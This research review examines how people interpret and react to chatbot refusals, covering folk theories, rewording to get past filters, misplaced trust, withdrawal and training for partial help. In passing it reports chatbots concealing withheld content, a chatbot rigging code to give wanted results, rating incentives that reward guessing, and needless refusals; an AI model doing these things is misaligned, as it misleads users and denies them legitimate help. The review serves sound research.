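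A fair amount of evidence supports this objection. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had decided what they wanted before the model refused anything. They played games with a goal they knew was forbidden, and one challenged friends and family to join in. Another was content without an explanation and described the activity as "messing around with things you don't understand". People who want entertainment or want to test limits, which were also common motives in the survey, need only a barrier to get past.

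Users can also form a theory about a refusal after trying to get round it. Someone who rewords a request and succeeds by luck may only then conclude that a particular word had caused the refusal. Or long experience with chatbots could lead to both the theories and the attempts, by giving people more theories about refusals and more confidence in challenging them. Li and colleagues concluded from their focus groups that folk theories shape how people deal with chatbots, but discussions held afterwards can't establish whether the theories or the behaviour came first.

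The objection is less convincing about how people try to get round a refusal. Someone who wants a murder-mystery scene still has to choose between explaining that it is for a party and replacing the word "poison". A belief about what is blocking the request may well guide that choice, although a copied tip could do so too. The social media case also shows that a belief can come before the attempt, because nobody would try to override an account's instructions unless they suspected that it had some.

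So motives probably have more influence on whether people try to get round a refusal, and their explanations of the refusal have more influence on how they try. If so, a company that corrects a false belief about forbidden words might lead more users to clarify what they want without reducing the number who try again. But no study described here tests this directly.

### An experiment that could separate them

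Some existing studies come close to testing what predicts attempts to get round a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided 599 people into five groups, whose AI system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, with or without an explanation. The researchers measured satisfaction, perceived accuracy and opinions of the system over 18 interactions, but not attempts to get round the refusals. All the refusals were abstentions, and any explanation given was that information was missing or conflicting.

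*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) varied how a chatbot responded and the user's intent. The response accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, and the intent for 0.04 percent. Seeing the chatbot's response strongly influenced how people thought it should respond, so a study needs to record beliefs at more than one point. Research on social media suggests also varying the type of moderator. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit users after a moderator had removed their content, starts from the prediction that people behave differently depending on whether the moderator was a bot, a team or an individual.

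To test the causal question, researchers would have to randomly assign the explanation and the motive separately. It would be better to change what people believe beforehand and then give everyone the same refusal. Varying the reasons given in the refusal would not work as well, because wording such as "I may have misunderstood you" is itself likely to prompt a clarification. A short video might be enough to change those beliefs, as it was in the experiment that presented language models as companions.

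One group would watch a video explaining that chatbots sometimes misunderstand requests, a second would watch one explaining that some filters react to particular words, and a third would watch an unrelated video. Both explanations are true of some systems. Researchers should not teach anyone that a chatbot has a suppressed "true self", because that claim is unsupported and could harm vulnerable people.

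Within each group, half the participants would earn a bonus for a finished murder-mystery scene, and the other half would be free to explore what the chatbot can do. Everyone would then ask for the scene, and a chatbot built for the study would refuse them all in the same words, without giving a reason. The researchers would record only each participant's next message, before the chatbot replied to it, so that a lucky success could not change anyone's theory. People who did not know which video a participant had watched would sort the messages into clarifying, rewording, repeating the request and giving up.

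If explanations affect whether people try to get round a refusal, the number of attempts should differ between the videos even among people with the same motive. If explanations affect only the form of the attempts, the number should stay about the same, but people who saw the video about misunderstandings should clarify more and those who saw the one about filters should reword more. If only the motive matters, only the bonus should make a difference. The analysis must compare people by the video they were assigned, because the beliefs they report may already be rationalizations.

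Researchers could test directly for rationalization by varying when they ask participants why they think the chatbot refused. Half would answer before sending their next message, and half afterwards. If those asked afterwards were more likely to call the refusal a mistake, sending the message had probably influenced their explanation. Asking early might change what people send, but comparing the two groups' messages would show whether it did.

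To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 50 to 60 percent, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group. Testing whether a video works differently for people with different motives would take considerably more people.

The video about filters might give people the idea of rewording without changing what they believe about the refusal. To test this, a fourth group could hear only that rewording sometimes helps, with no explanation of why. If these people reworded as often as those who had learned about filters, the tip alone would be enough to explain the rewording.

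## Measuring misplaced trust

Refusals may also affect how far people trust the answers a chatbot does give. Trust is misplaced when someone relies on a chatbot more, or for other reasons, than its actual reliability warrants. Three beliefs could lead people to do this:

- A chatbot that sometimes refuses must be right when it answers.
- An answer that got past the safeguards must be safe.
- A chatbot with a caring tone must offer the legal or professional protection that a therapist would.

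These beliefs take things that are often true of people and companies and apply them to chatbots. An adviser who admits ignorance on one subject may be more careful on others, companies block some dangerous replies, and therapists owe their clients confidentiality.

### Refusals and the accuracy of other answers

Nahar and colleagues tested whether refusals make a system's other answers seem more accurate. They chose 36 everyday questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each. The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 of the questions, each with one prewritten reply that appeared on screen as if the system were typing it.

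The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar. Some groups also saw a reason for the refusal, either that information was missing or that it conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

| System | Correct answers, false answers, refusals | Satisfaction with each | Perceived accuracy of correct and false answers |
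|---|---|---|---|
| Never refused | 9, 9, 0 | 3.78, 2.97, none | 3.98, 3.06 |
| Refused occasionally, no reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.75, 2.98, 1.23 | 3.86, 3.06 |
| Refused occasionally, with a reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.77, 2.99, 1.91 | 3.89, 3.05 |
| Refused often, no reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.75, 3.03, 1.24 | 3.92, 3.11 |
| Refused often, with a reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.78, 3.09, 1.41 | 3.91, 3.16 |

People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones.

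The ratings show no sign that refusals made the other answers more believable. The largest increase was 0.10 points, for false answers from the system that refused often and gave reasons, and this is well within chance. Participants did take a refusal as a sign that the system was uncertain about that question, but they did not conclude that it was surer of everything else. When they guessed the system's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, their guesses were about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers.

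This is good evidence against a large effect, although the design gave the belief little chance to form. Half of each system's answers were false, so anyone who spotted a few of them had reason to doubt the rest. The replies also came in random order, so people rated, on average, a third of the answers before seeing any refusal in the groups with two refusals, and a fifth in the groups with four. A chatbot that is nearly always right and occasionally declines might leave a different impression. The experiment also doesn't show what people infer when a chatbot cites a rule.

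Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal by 0.68 points in the groups that saw two refusals, but by only 0.18 points in the groups that saw four, which could be chance. Without a reason, people disliked each refusal equally whether they saw two or four. Even with reasons, two refusals lowered average satisfaction across all 18 replies from 3.38 to 3.21, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation that was only just statistically significant. Participants' overall opinion of the system, which covered qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, did not measurably differ between the five groups.

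Nahar and colleagues also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People one standard deviation below the average on this measure rated correct answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones. For people one standard deviation above it, the gap was 0.72 points, and they rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. So the people who most favored a system that always answers were somewhat worse at recognizing its false answers.

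After the session, participants agreed fairly strongly (4.12 out of 5) that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, but they gave very low ratings to the abstentions they received. A company that asked only the ethics question would wrongly expect users to welcome abstentions.

### Answers that passed a check

There is little direct evidence on whether users assume an answer is safe because the safeguards let it through. This belief would be risky because safeguards mostly screen for forbidden content, not mistakes. A filter for violence and weapons isn't designed to stop a reply that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine.

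The closest evidence comes from a tool that checks replies independently of the chatbot's maker. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second language model looks for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. The extension ran silently for a week, then for the next week labelled each reply with either the number of issues or "No issues detected".

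One participant reported feeling "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Five people's trust in chatbots rose between the two weeks, and four of them connected this with the extension's reassurance or with replies it had not flagged. Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often (2.93 on a five-point scale, down from 3.64 the week before). Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the extension may have made people feel less need to check replies themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and people may have used chatbots for different things in the second week.

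The warnings had the opposite effect on many participants. Thirty-eight of the 45 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful, and their average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87. The tool could therefore increase doubt about flagged replies and reduce it about unflagged ones. The reassurance was not well founded, because in a test on 100 conversations, the output of the extension's model matched the researchers' judgment of whether a conversation contained a problem only 75 percent of the time.

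Research on misinformation has found a similar pattern. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes the "implied truth effect" studied by Pennycook and colleagues. When some false headlines carry a warning, people trust the unmarked ones more because they assume those passed a fact check. In a passage quoted in *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, Pennycook and colleagues explain that a missing warning may mean either that a headline passed a check or that nobody has checked it. The effect shrinks when some verified headlines are labelled as true, according to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021).

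A refusal might work like one of these warnings and make the chatbot's other answers seem approved. But a warning on a headline is about whether the headline is true, while a refusal is often about what the user asked for. Users also seldom see that a safeguard has checked an answer, whereas people in the browser study saw a label under every reply. To test the belief directly, researchers could have one group see the chatbot refuse an obviously dangerous request while a second group sees no refusal. They could then show both groups the same subtly dangerous advice and ask how safe it would be to follow.

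### Sympathy and confidentiality

The belief that conversations with a chatbot have the same legal protection as conversations with a therapist is better documented. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024. All used general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

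Seven of the 21 participants believed that health regulations such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, protected these conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work for them, and it doesn't cover most chatbot services. One participant had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which she had clicked to accept, contained the same promise. Another reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have "all the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA".

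Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants mistook humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. The interviews only partly support this. The two people just quoted pointed to the terms of service and the chatbot's database, and a third argued that health information is sensitive whoever receives it. None of these reasons is about the chatbot's tone. One woman even felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her. A caring tone may well encourage people to say more, but the study doesn't show that it causes the belief about the law.

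The sample is also too small to show how common the belief is. Even if the 21 people had been randomly sampled, finding the belief in seven of them would mean that anywhere from about 15 to 57 percent of such users could hold it. But the interviews show that the belief can affect behavior. People who thought companies or the government were responsible for protecting their data tended to share more and take fewer precautions than those who thought they were responsible themselves.

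Correcting the belief might not be enough to change what people share. Seventeen of the 21 participants admitted they had only a vague idea of what happened to their data, and none wanted to stop using the chatbot. About half said they couldn't afford or easily reach professional help. Seven recognized that sharing could harm them but thought the immediate relief was worth it.

Kwesi and colleagues did not ask about refusals, which could strengthen or weaken the belief. A chatbot that gently declines to diagnose a user and suggests a therapist may sound like a professional who knows the limits of the job. The same reply could also remind the user that the chatbot is not a therapist. An interviewer could test this by asking users who else might read the conversation and what law, if any, would stop them.

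### Calculating the gap

To find out whether trust in its chatbot's answers is misplaced, a company has to compare users' confidence with the chatbot's accuracy. A single accuracy figure is not enough because, as Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots*, a chatbot's rate of true statements depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and can change whenever the company adjusts the system. The comparison therefore needs a fixed set of questions with known answers.

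Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, show how to measure misplaced trust. In their study, 301 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then grouped the answers by these estimates and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

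Suppose, with invented numbers, that people judge 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 16 points. It ignores direction, so it counts the ten answers that people trusted too little along with the 90 they trusted too much. Average confidence was 79 percent and accuracy 65 percent, so people were overconfident by 14 points overall. A company measuring misplaced trust should report both figures.

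Suppose the chatbot starts to abstain on 20 of these questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong. It is then right on 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 percent. If people's average confidence in its answers rises to 85 percent, they trust it more, but their overconfidence falls from 14 points to 10. The belief that a chatbot is more accurate because it sometimes refuses would be partly correct here. If it had instead refused unrelated requests about weapons, its accuracy on the 100 questions would still be 65 percent, and the same rise in confidence would increase the overconfidence to 20 points.

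Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the invented example of 100 answers, AUC is about 0.57, counting ties as half. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

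Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, calibration error fell and people got better at telling the two apart.

The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, so the scores may not apply to current chatbots. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, and only 50 to 63 percent of the answers were right. People used to a more reliable chatbot would look overconfident on these questions, so a company should choose questions that resemble what its users ask.

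### What user ratings reward

Companies tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a false answer scored about 3 for satisfaction, while even the best-liked refusals averaged 1.91. Training a model to maximize these scores would encourage guessing, because even an answer certain to be wrong would score higher than an honest abstention.

If the system with nine correct and nine false answers could identify four of the false ones and abstain on those, it would make five errors instead of nine and lose no correct answers. Yet if people rated each kind of reply as they did in the experiment, their average satisfaction would fall from 3.38 to about 2.99 if the system gave no reasons for abstaining, and to about 3.03 if it did.

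Real tuning may not be this lopsided. Companies can instruct raters to mark down invented facts, and Nahar and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings. Raters might also penalize abstention less when scoring a whole session, since overall opinions barely differed between the groups. But people with a high need for closure rated the systems that refused lower overall, so their ratings would favor guesses that they are less able to recognize as false.

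Automatic scoring can create the same incentive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. On a test with four choices, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p)λ on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

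The size of the penalty is hard to get right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used this rule to train a small model on school math problems, about 70 percent of which it could solve at the start. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent accuracy, the model still answered 94 percent of the problems, because training soon made it accurate enough. When the threshold was 90 percent, the model's accuracy reached about 80 percent at most, and it stopped answering altogether.

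*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a more useful middle setting of the reward for abstaining, using another small model that answered medical questions. With a low reward, the model got 39 percent right and abstained on 3 percent. With the middle reward, it abstained on 21 percent and got just as many right, so the added abstentions mostly replaced answers that would have been wrong. With a high reward, it abstained on 73 percent and got only 13 percent right.

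Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers doesn't seem to be enough to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never abstained, even when they would lose 100 points for a wrong answer and answering made sense only if they were more than 99 percent certain.

For systems tuned on user ratings, Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring satisfaction separately from whether answers are correct and refusals are appropriate. A company could also tell some raters which answers are false before they score them. If those raters still preferred the false answers to abstentions, better fact-checking by raters would not remove the incentive to guess, and the company would have to score abstentions on something other than satisfaction.

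## Measuring withdrawal after refusals

Some users withdraw after a refusal instead of accepting it or trying to get around it. They may end the conversation, stop discussing a subject with the chatbot, use it less, or switch to another chatbot. Researchers need separate data on each kind of withdrawal because a person may do one without the others. For example, someone who never mentions their health to ChatGPT again may still use it every day for work.

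| What the user does | Data that would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation | Whether people write again after a refusal, compared with people who got an answer to the same request | Leaving with the answer, or an interruption |
| Hides a topic | The same people's requests by subject before and after, plus interviews | No longer needing the topic, or raising it in other words |
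| Uses the chatbot less | Each person's use over several weeks, compared with similar people who met no refusal | A holiday, or the end of a project |
| Moves to another chatbot | The same person's use of several chatbots | Using a second chatbot alongside the first |

### What the provider's logs miss

Suppose 100 people ask for the murder-mystery scene and get it, while another 100 are refused. In each group, 60 people write nothing more. Most of those who got the scene stopped because they had what they wanted, while most of those who were refused gave up. A company that counted only departures would conclude that the refusal made no difference. Even among the people it refused, the company can't tell who gave up, who wrote the scene themselves and who opened another chatbot.

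Users seldom complain when something goes wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model found a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. These figures exclude refusals at the start of a conversation. They also depend on the model's judgment, since nobody asked the users whether they had left dissatisfied.

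A company can still estimate whether refusals make people more likely to stop writing. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, did this using requests that a model may refuse once and answer the next time. For example, two people sent the open model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech, and only the person who got an answer kept writing after the other was refused. Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting statistically for what people had asked, and measured whether they wrote again after the first reply.

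The data came from WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and included only requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave a precise enough estimate, seven showed a drop of 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points after refusals. The other six showed no clear effect.

The adjustment matters because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue, whatever reply they get. For the open model Koala-13b, a simple comparison suggested that refusals lowered the continuation rate by 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and could be due to chance. The effect also depends on who is asking. GPT-4o's refusals reduced continuation by 7.6 points in a general sample of WildChat conversations and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests.

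Continuing to write after a refusal isn't a sign of satisfaction either. In one GPT-3.5 dataset, people seemed more likely to write again after being refused, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that they were less likely to. Of their follow-up messages, 41 percent were empty, which made the model reply again, and 78 percent of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request.

Kireyev's method measures the first kind of withdrawal well, but it doesn't show whether anyone came back the next day. The models studied are mostly old, and these research sites' users include many enthusiasts and testers, so a company should run the analysis on its own logs. For longer-term departures, Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020), in which about 45 percent of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. That figure alone can't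 show that the failure caused people to leave, because it omits users who experienced such a failure and stayed.

### Refusals in mental health conversations

Interviews can reveal why people stop replying after a refusal. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025: 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support specialists. Thirteen of the users had been refused when seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

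Survey respondents rated the psychological effect of refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint. Across both groups, respondents expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, which over-represent bad experiences, so these ratings don't describe refusals in general.

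In the interviews, users said refusals made them feel misjudged, insulted or watched. One had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT replied, "I can't break curses for you." The user, who had not wanted to break a curse, found such replies insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks". The participant whose remarks about alcohol and aging drew a refusal felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor. They had valued being able to talk without judgment, but now wondered what "they" would do with the information. Someone with this worry has a reason to hide a topic, although the study doesn't report that this participant did so.

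Users reacted to refusals in different ways. One first felt angry and sad, as if losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to suggest getting help. Another accepted that it was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help. The user with the prayer switched to Gemini, which also "couldn't go as deep as I wanted" but offered some guidance. In ChatGPT's logs, a person who leaves to visit a crisis center may look the same as one who leaves in despair, even though the refusal was meant to lead to the first outcome.

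The professionals generally supported sending people to human care, but many would have handled the conversation differently. When a user asked where to find meth, one said a clinician would ask, "what are you seeking from this?", because the person might need the drug for a landlord who would then overlook the rent. For suicidal thoughts, another described asking about plans, intent and means, then having the person rate from one to five how close they were to acting.

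Others would have the chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings before redirecting them, or offer a choice between the 988 crisis line and a text service. One suggested the chatbot could later ask whom the person had called. Several wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them, much as therapists tell new patients when they must break confidentiality.

One therapist said that clients, too, sometimes react to an emergency report by deciding, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything", but that a therapist can try to repair the relationship afterwards. The study didn't test whether any of these methods would work for a chatbot. Follow-up questions could help someone who feels misjudged, but they also collect more sensitive information, which might worsen the fear of being watched.

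### Companion users and filter changes

People who use chatbots as friends or partners may see a new filter as a change in someone they know. The best-known case is Replika, a companion app that removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), users flooded Reddit with posts about grief, betrayal and loss.

*Technically Love* covers 3,292 posts by 2,817 people who described romantic relationships with AI between 2017 and 2025. About a quarter of the posts concerned platforms' rules and moderation. Besides blaming updates and censorship, some users interpreted a less sexual reply as a change in their partner's personality. A few thought human moderators were influencing the replies during the chat.

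Some users asked whether a paid subscription would bring the old behavior back. Others requested or recommended apps with looser moderation. Several abandoned a platform but continued to use AI companions, and the study links these departures partly to unclear rules and to companies that users couldn't reach. Few thought the lack of clarity was enough reason to stop using such apps altogether. But about 91 percent of the people who posted did so only once, so the posts can't show how many of those who complained later left.

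Users can also keep talking about a topic but disguise it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), based on interviews with people who have AI companions, describes a participant who wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safeguards. A company that counted romantic words might conclude that this person had lost interest in romance.

Filters may help some users cut back on chatbot use, which may be good for them even if the company loses activity. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that some teenagers stopped using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, partly because it had become too censored. One teenager, who had spent more than ten hours a day on the app, felt it "lost its spark" after the developers banned violent content.

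Changes to a companion can also distress users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, removed features and restrictions on access. Reddit posts immediately afterwards expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship. But unless users had lost access completely, the study included only disruptions with existing evidence of a negative reaction, so the average filter change probably has a smaller effect. The study also measured what communities posted, so it can't show whether particular people became more distressed, used the app less or left.

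### Reactions to new models

Complaints after a model release are even harder to connect to refusals, because many things change at once. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, comparing those before and after each release. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. Users complained about losing GPT-4o, being forced to upgrade, and worse performance in writing and coding. After GPT-5.1, complaints about limitations and censorship fell, but so did several other kinds of complaints, so the drop can't be attributed to a change in refusals.

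Negative posts about DeepSeek-R1 rose more, by 16 points. Some users objected when it refused political questions or deleted its answers, but many more complaints were about errors, downtime and failed access. Posts that mentioned only this model also rose from 119 to 2,253, so much of the change reflects new people joining the discussion.

Neither result shows how many people stopped using ChatGPT. People who complain about GPT-5 may keep using it, and those who leave ChatGPT may also leave its forum. Long-run counts of complaints on r/ChatGPT have the same weakness.

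### Dissatisfied people who stay

Many people keep using chatbots they distrust. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, of whom 35 used chatbots and one abstained. Almost all had encountered invented facts, and 25 described losing trust. Most adapted by rewording their prompts (32 students) or checking answers against other sources (31).

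Twenty-two people had stopped using chatbots for particular tasks. One stopped asking for research papers after receiving fake ones, because checking them took as long as searching. Another, a student, found that ChatGPT had added a function to their code that produced the results they wanted to see. The student then used the chatbot for programming only as a last resort, but continued to use it for less demanding work. A count of active users would not show either change.

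Viana and colleagues suggest that forgiveness helps people keep using a chatbot after it fails. Someone who treats a chatbot as a person can excuse a failure as the kind of mistake people make. Twenty participants switched between describing the chatbot as a tool and as something like a person, and one thanked it while insisting that it was "just a mathematical framework". But the researchers acknowledge that interviews are poorly suited to measuring forgiveness, so its effect on continued use remains a hypothesis.

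Pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. Participants mentioned the time they saved, heavy workloads and competition from other students. They may have stayed because leaving would have meant losing time or falling behind, so continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction.

This is good evidence that not every bad experience drives people away, but it mostly concerns errors. A student can correct a faulty answer, whereas a refusal may leave nothing to correct. People who chat for pleasure also have no deadline to keep them using the chatbot, though attachment to a companion chatbot may keep them there.

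### Where people go

The evidence that dissatisfied users move to chatbots with fewer safeguards comes from users' own statements. In *Technically Love*, people recommended apps for their looser moderation, which shows a preference but not how many people followed the advice. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* said they had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Many decided to move because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate of people with AI companions.

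Some of these destinations don't fit the idea that users are looking for fewer safeguards. Claude and Gemini also refuse requests, and a model that someone runs at home can too. People can also move because they have no choice. After the companion app Soulmate closed, users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere (Banks, cited by Do and colleagues).

None of these studies measured migration, meaning a lasting fall in the use of one chatbot and a rise in the use of another. Measuring it would require participants who agreed to share their use of every chatbot for several weeks before and after a refusal. A visit to Gemini after ChatGPT refuses something would not show migration, because many people already use both. Among Viana and colleagues' participants, 33 used ChatGPT, 10 Gemini, 6 Claude and 15 some other chatbot.

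Researchers could then compare people who were refused with people who got an answer to a nearly identical request, as Kireyev did within single conversations. A larger shift among those who were refused would suggest that the refusal contributed to it. To find out whether people had moved to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, researchers would also need to send each refused request to both chatbots several times and compare how often each chatbot declined.

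## Choosing what a refusal says

A company can choose the wording of a refusal, though not what users conclude from it. Suppose someone planning the murder-mystery party asks for a scene in which a guest is poisoned, and wants it to include a real poison and a dose that would work. Most of this request is harmless, but the company's rules forbid giving a workable dose. The chatbot could reply in several ways.

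| Form | Reply | What the user can learn about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Nothing: the obstacle could be the murder, the poison, the dose or a fault |
| Refusal with a reason | "I won't write this, because our rules forbid giving a deadly dose, even in fiction." | Which detail is the problem, and that a rule forbids it |
| Redirection | "I can't write that scene, but I can suggest clues that lead your guests to the culprit." | That something is off limits, but not what |
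| Clarifying question | "Does the poison have to be real, or would an invented one do?" | A hint that the real poison is the problem |
| Open partial help | The scene with an invented poison, then "I left out a real poison and dose, because our rules forbid them." | What is missing, and why |
| Silent partial help | The scene with "a few bitter drops" of something unnamed, and no comment | Nothing, and the user may not notice the gap |

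Giving partial help without telling the user it is partial is a form of evasion. A clarifying question is honest only if the answer can change what happens next. If a classifier will block a requested scene whatever the user replies, the question wastes their time. People interviewed about mental health chatbots wanted clarifying questions, but the experiments described below did not test them.

### What users prefer

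*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how people react to different refusals. It compared four styles, labelled baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One experiment covered requests the chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and another covered requests that policy stopped it from fulfilling. Participants found the baseline style, a brief refusal with no reason, significantly more frustrating than the others and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Every reply was a refusal, so the study couldn't show how any of the styles compares with partial help.

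*Let Them Down Easy!* made that comparison with 480 people in the United States. Each person judged eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance to everyday questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", while playing a role that made the question harmless or harmful. For the vaccine question, the role was either a medical student or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. Each person saw full help four times and each of the four alternatives once, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how far each alternative fell below full help on seven-point scales.

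| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Perceived transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal recovered about 0.8 points of satisfaction, and giving partial help recovered about 2 points. On this evidence, a company should give as much of the requested help as its rules allow.

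However, GPT-4o gave partial help in this experiment without saying that anything was missing. It was instructed to write replies that seemed cooperative but were "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Participants mostly took these replies for real help, rating them only 1.34 points less compliant than full help, compared with 4.18 points less for bare refusals. They also rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, even though the replies concealed that the chatbot was withholding something. Researchers therefore can't detect this kind of concealment by asking users how transparent a chatbot seems.

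The experiment is good evidence that people prefer a partial answer to none. It doesn't show that they prefer not to be told what is missing, because no participant saw a partial answer that said what it left out. The questions also make refusing look worse than it is. Few people would expect a chatbot to refuse to explain vaccines, so a refusal may have seemed more absurd than it would for a request about poison.

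The reply's form mattered far more than the user's intent. The paper also reports that people in harmful roles reacted worse to refusals than people in harmless ones, but its own figures show the opposite, at least for people acting out a role. For each participant, the chatbot withheld full help from either all the harmless requests or all the harmful ones. The role and the reply therefore determined whether the chatbot had treated a request correctly, yet the regression includes correctness as a separate factor. This leaves the individual coefficients without a clear meaning, although adding them up still gives the predicted rating for each combination of role and reply. Compared with full help for the same role, a refusal with a reason lowered satisfaction by 3.16 points in harmless roles and 2.21 in harmful ones, while partial help lowered it by 1.56 and 1.25.

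### Training a model to give partial help

*Let Them Down Easy!* also found that the nine language models it tested seldom gave partial help, and that the scoring models used in training often ranked such responses last. OpenAI has since built a training method around the idea and used it for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

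Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests to OpenAI's older model o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full but replied to the blunter one with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A user who tried both would correctly conclude that the wording was the obstacle.

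The new method judges the reply instead of the request. First, the model learns from examples to choose between three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then practices, and two scoring models grade each reply for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

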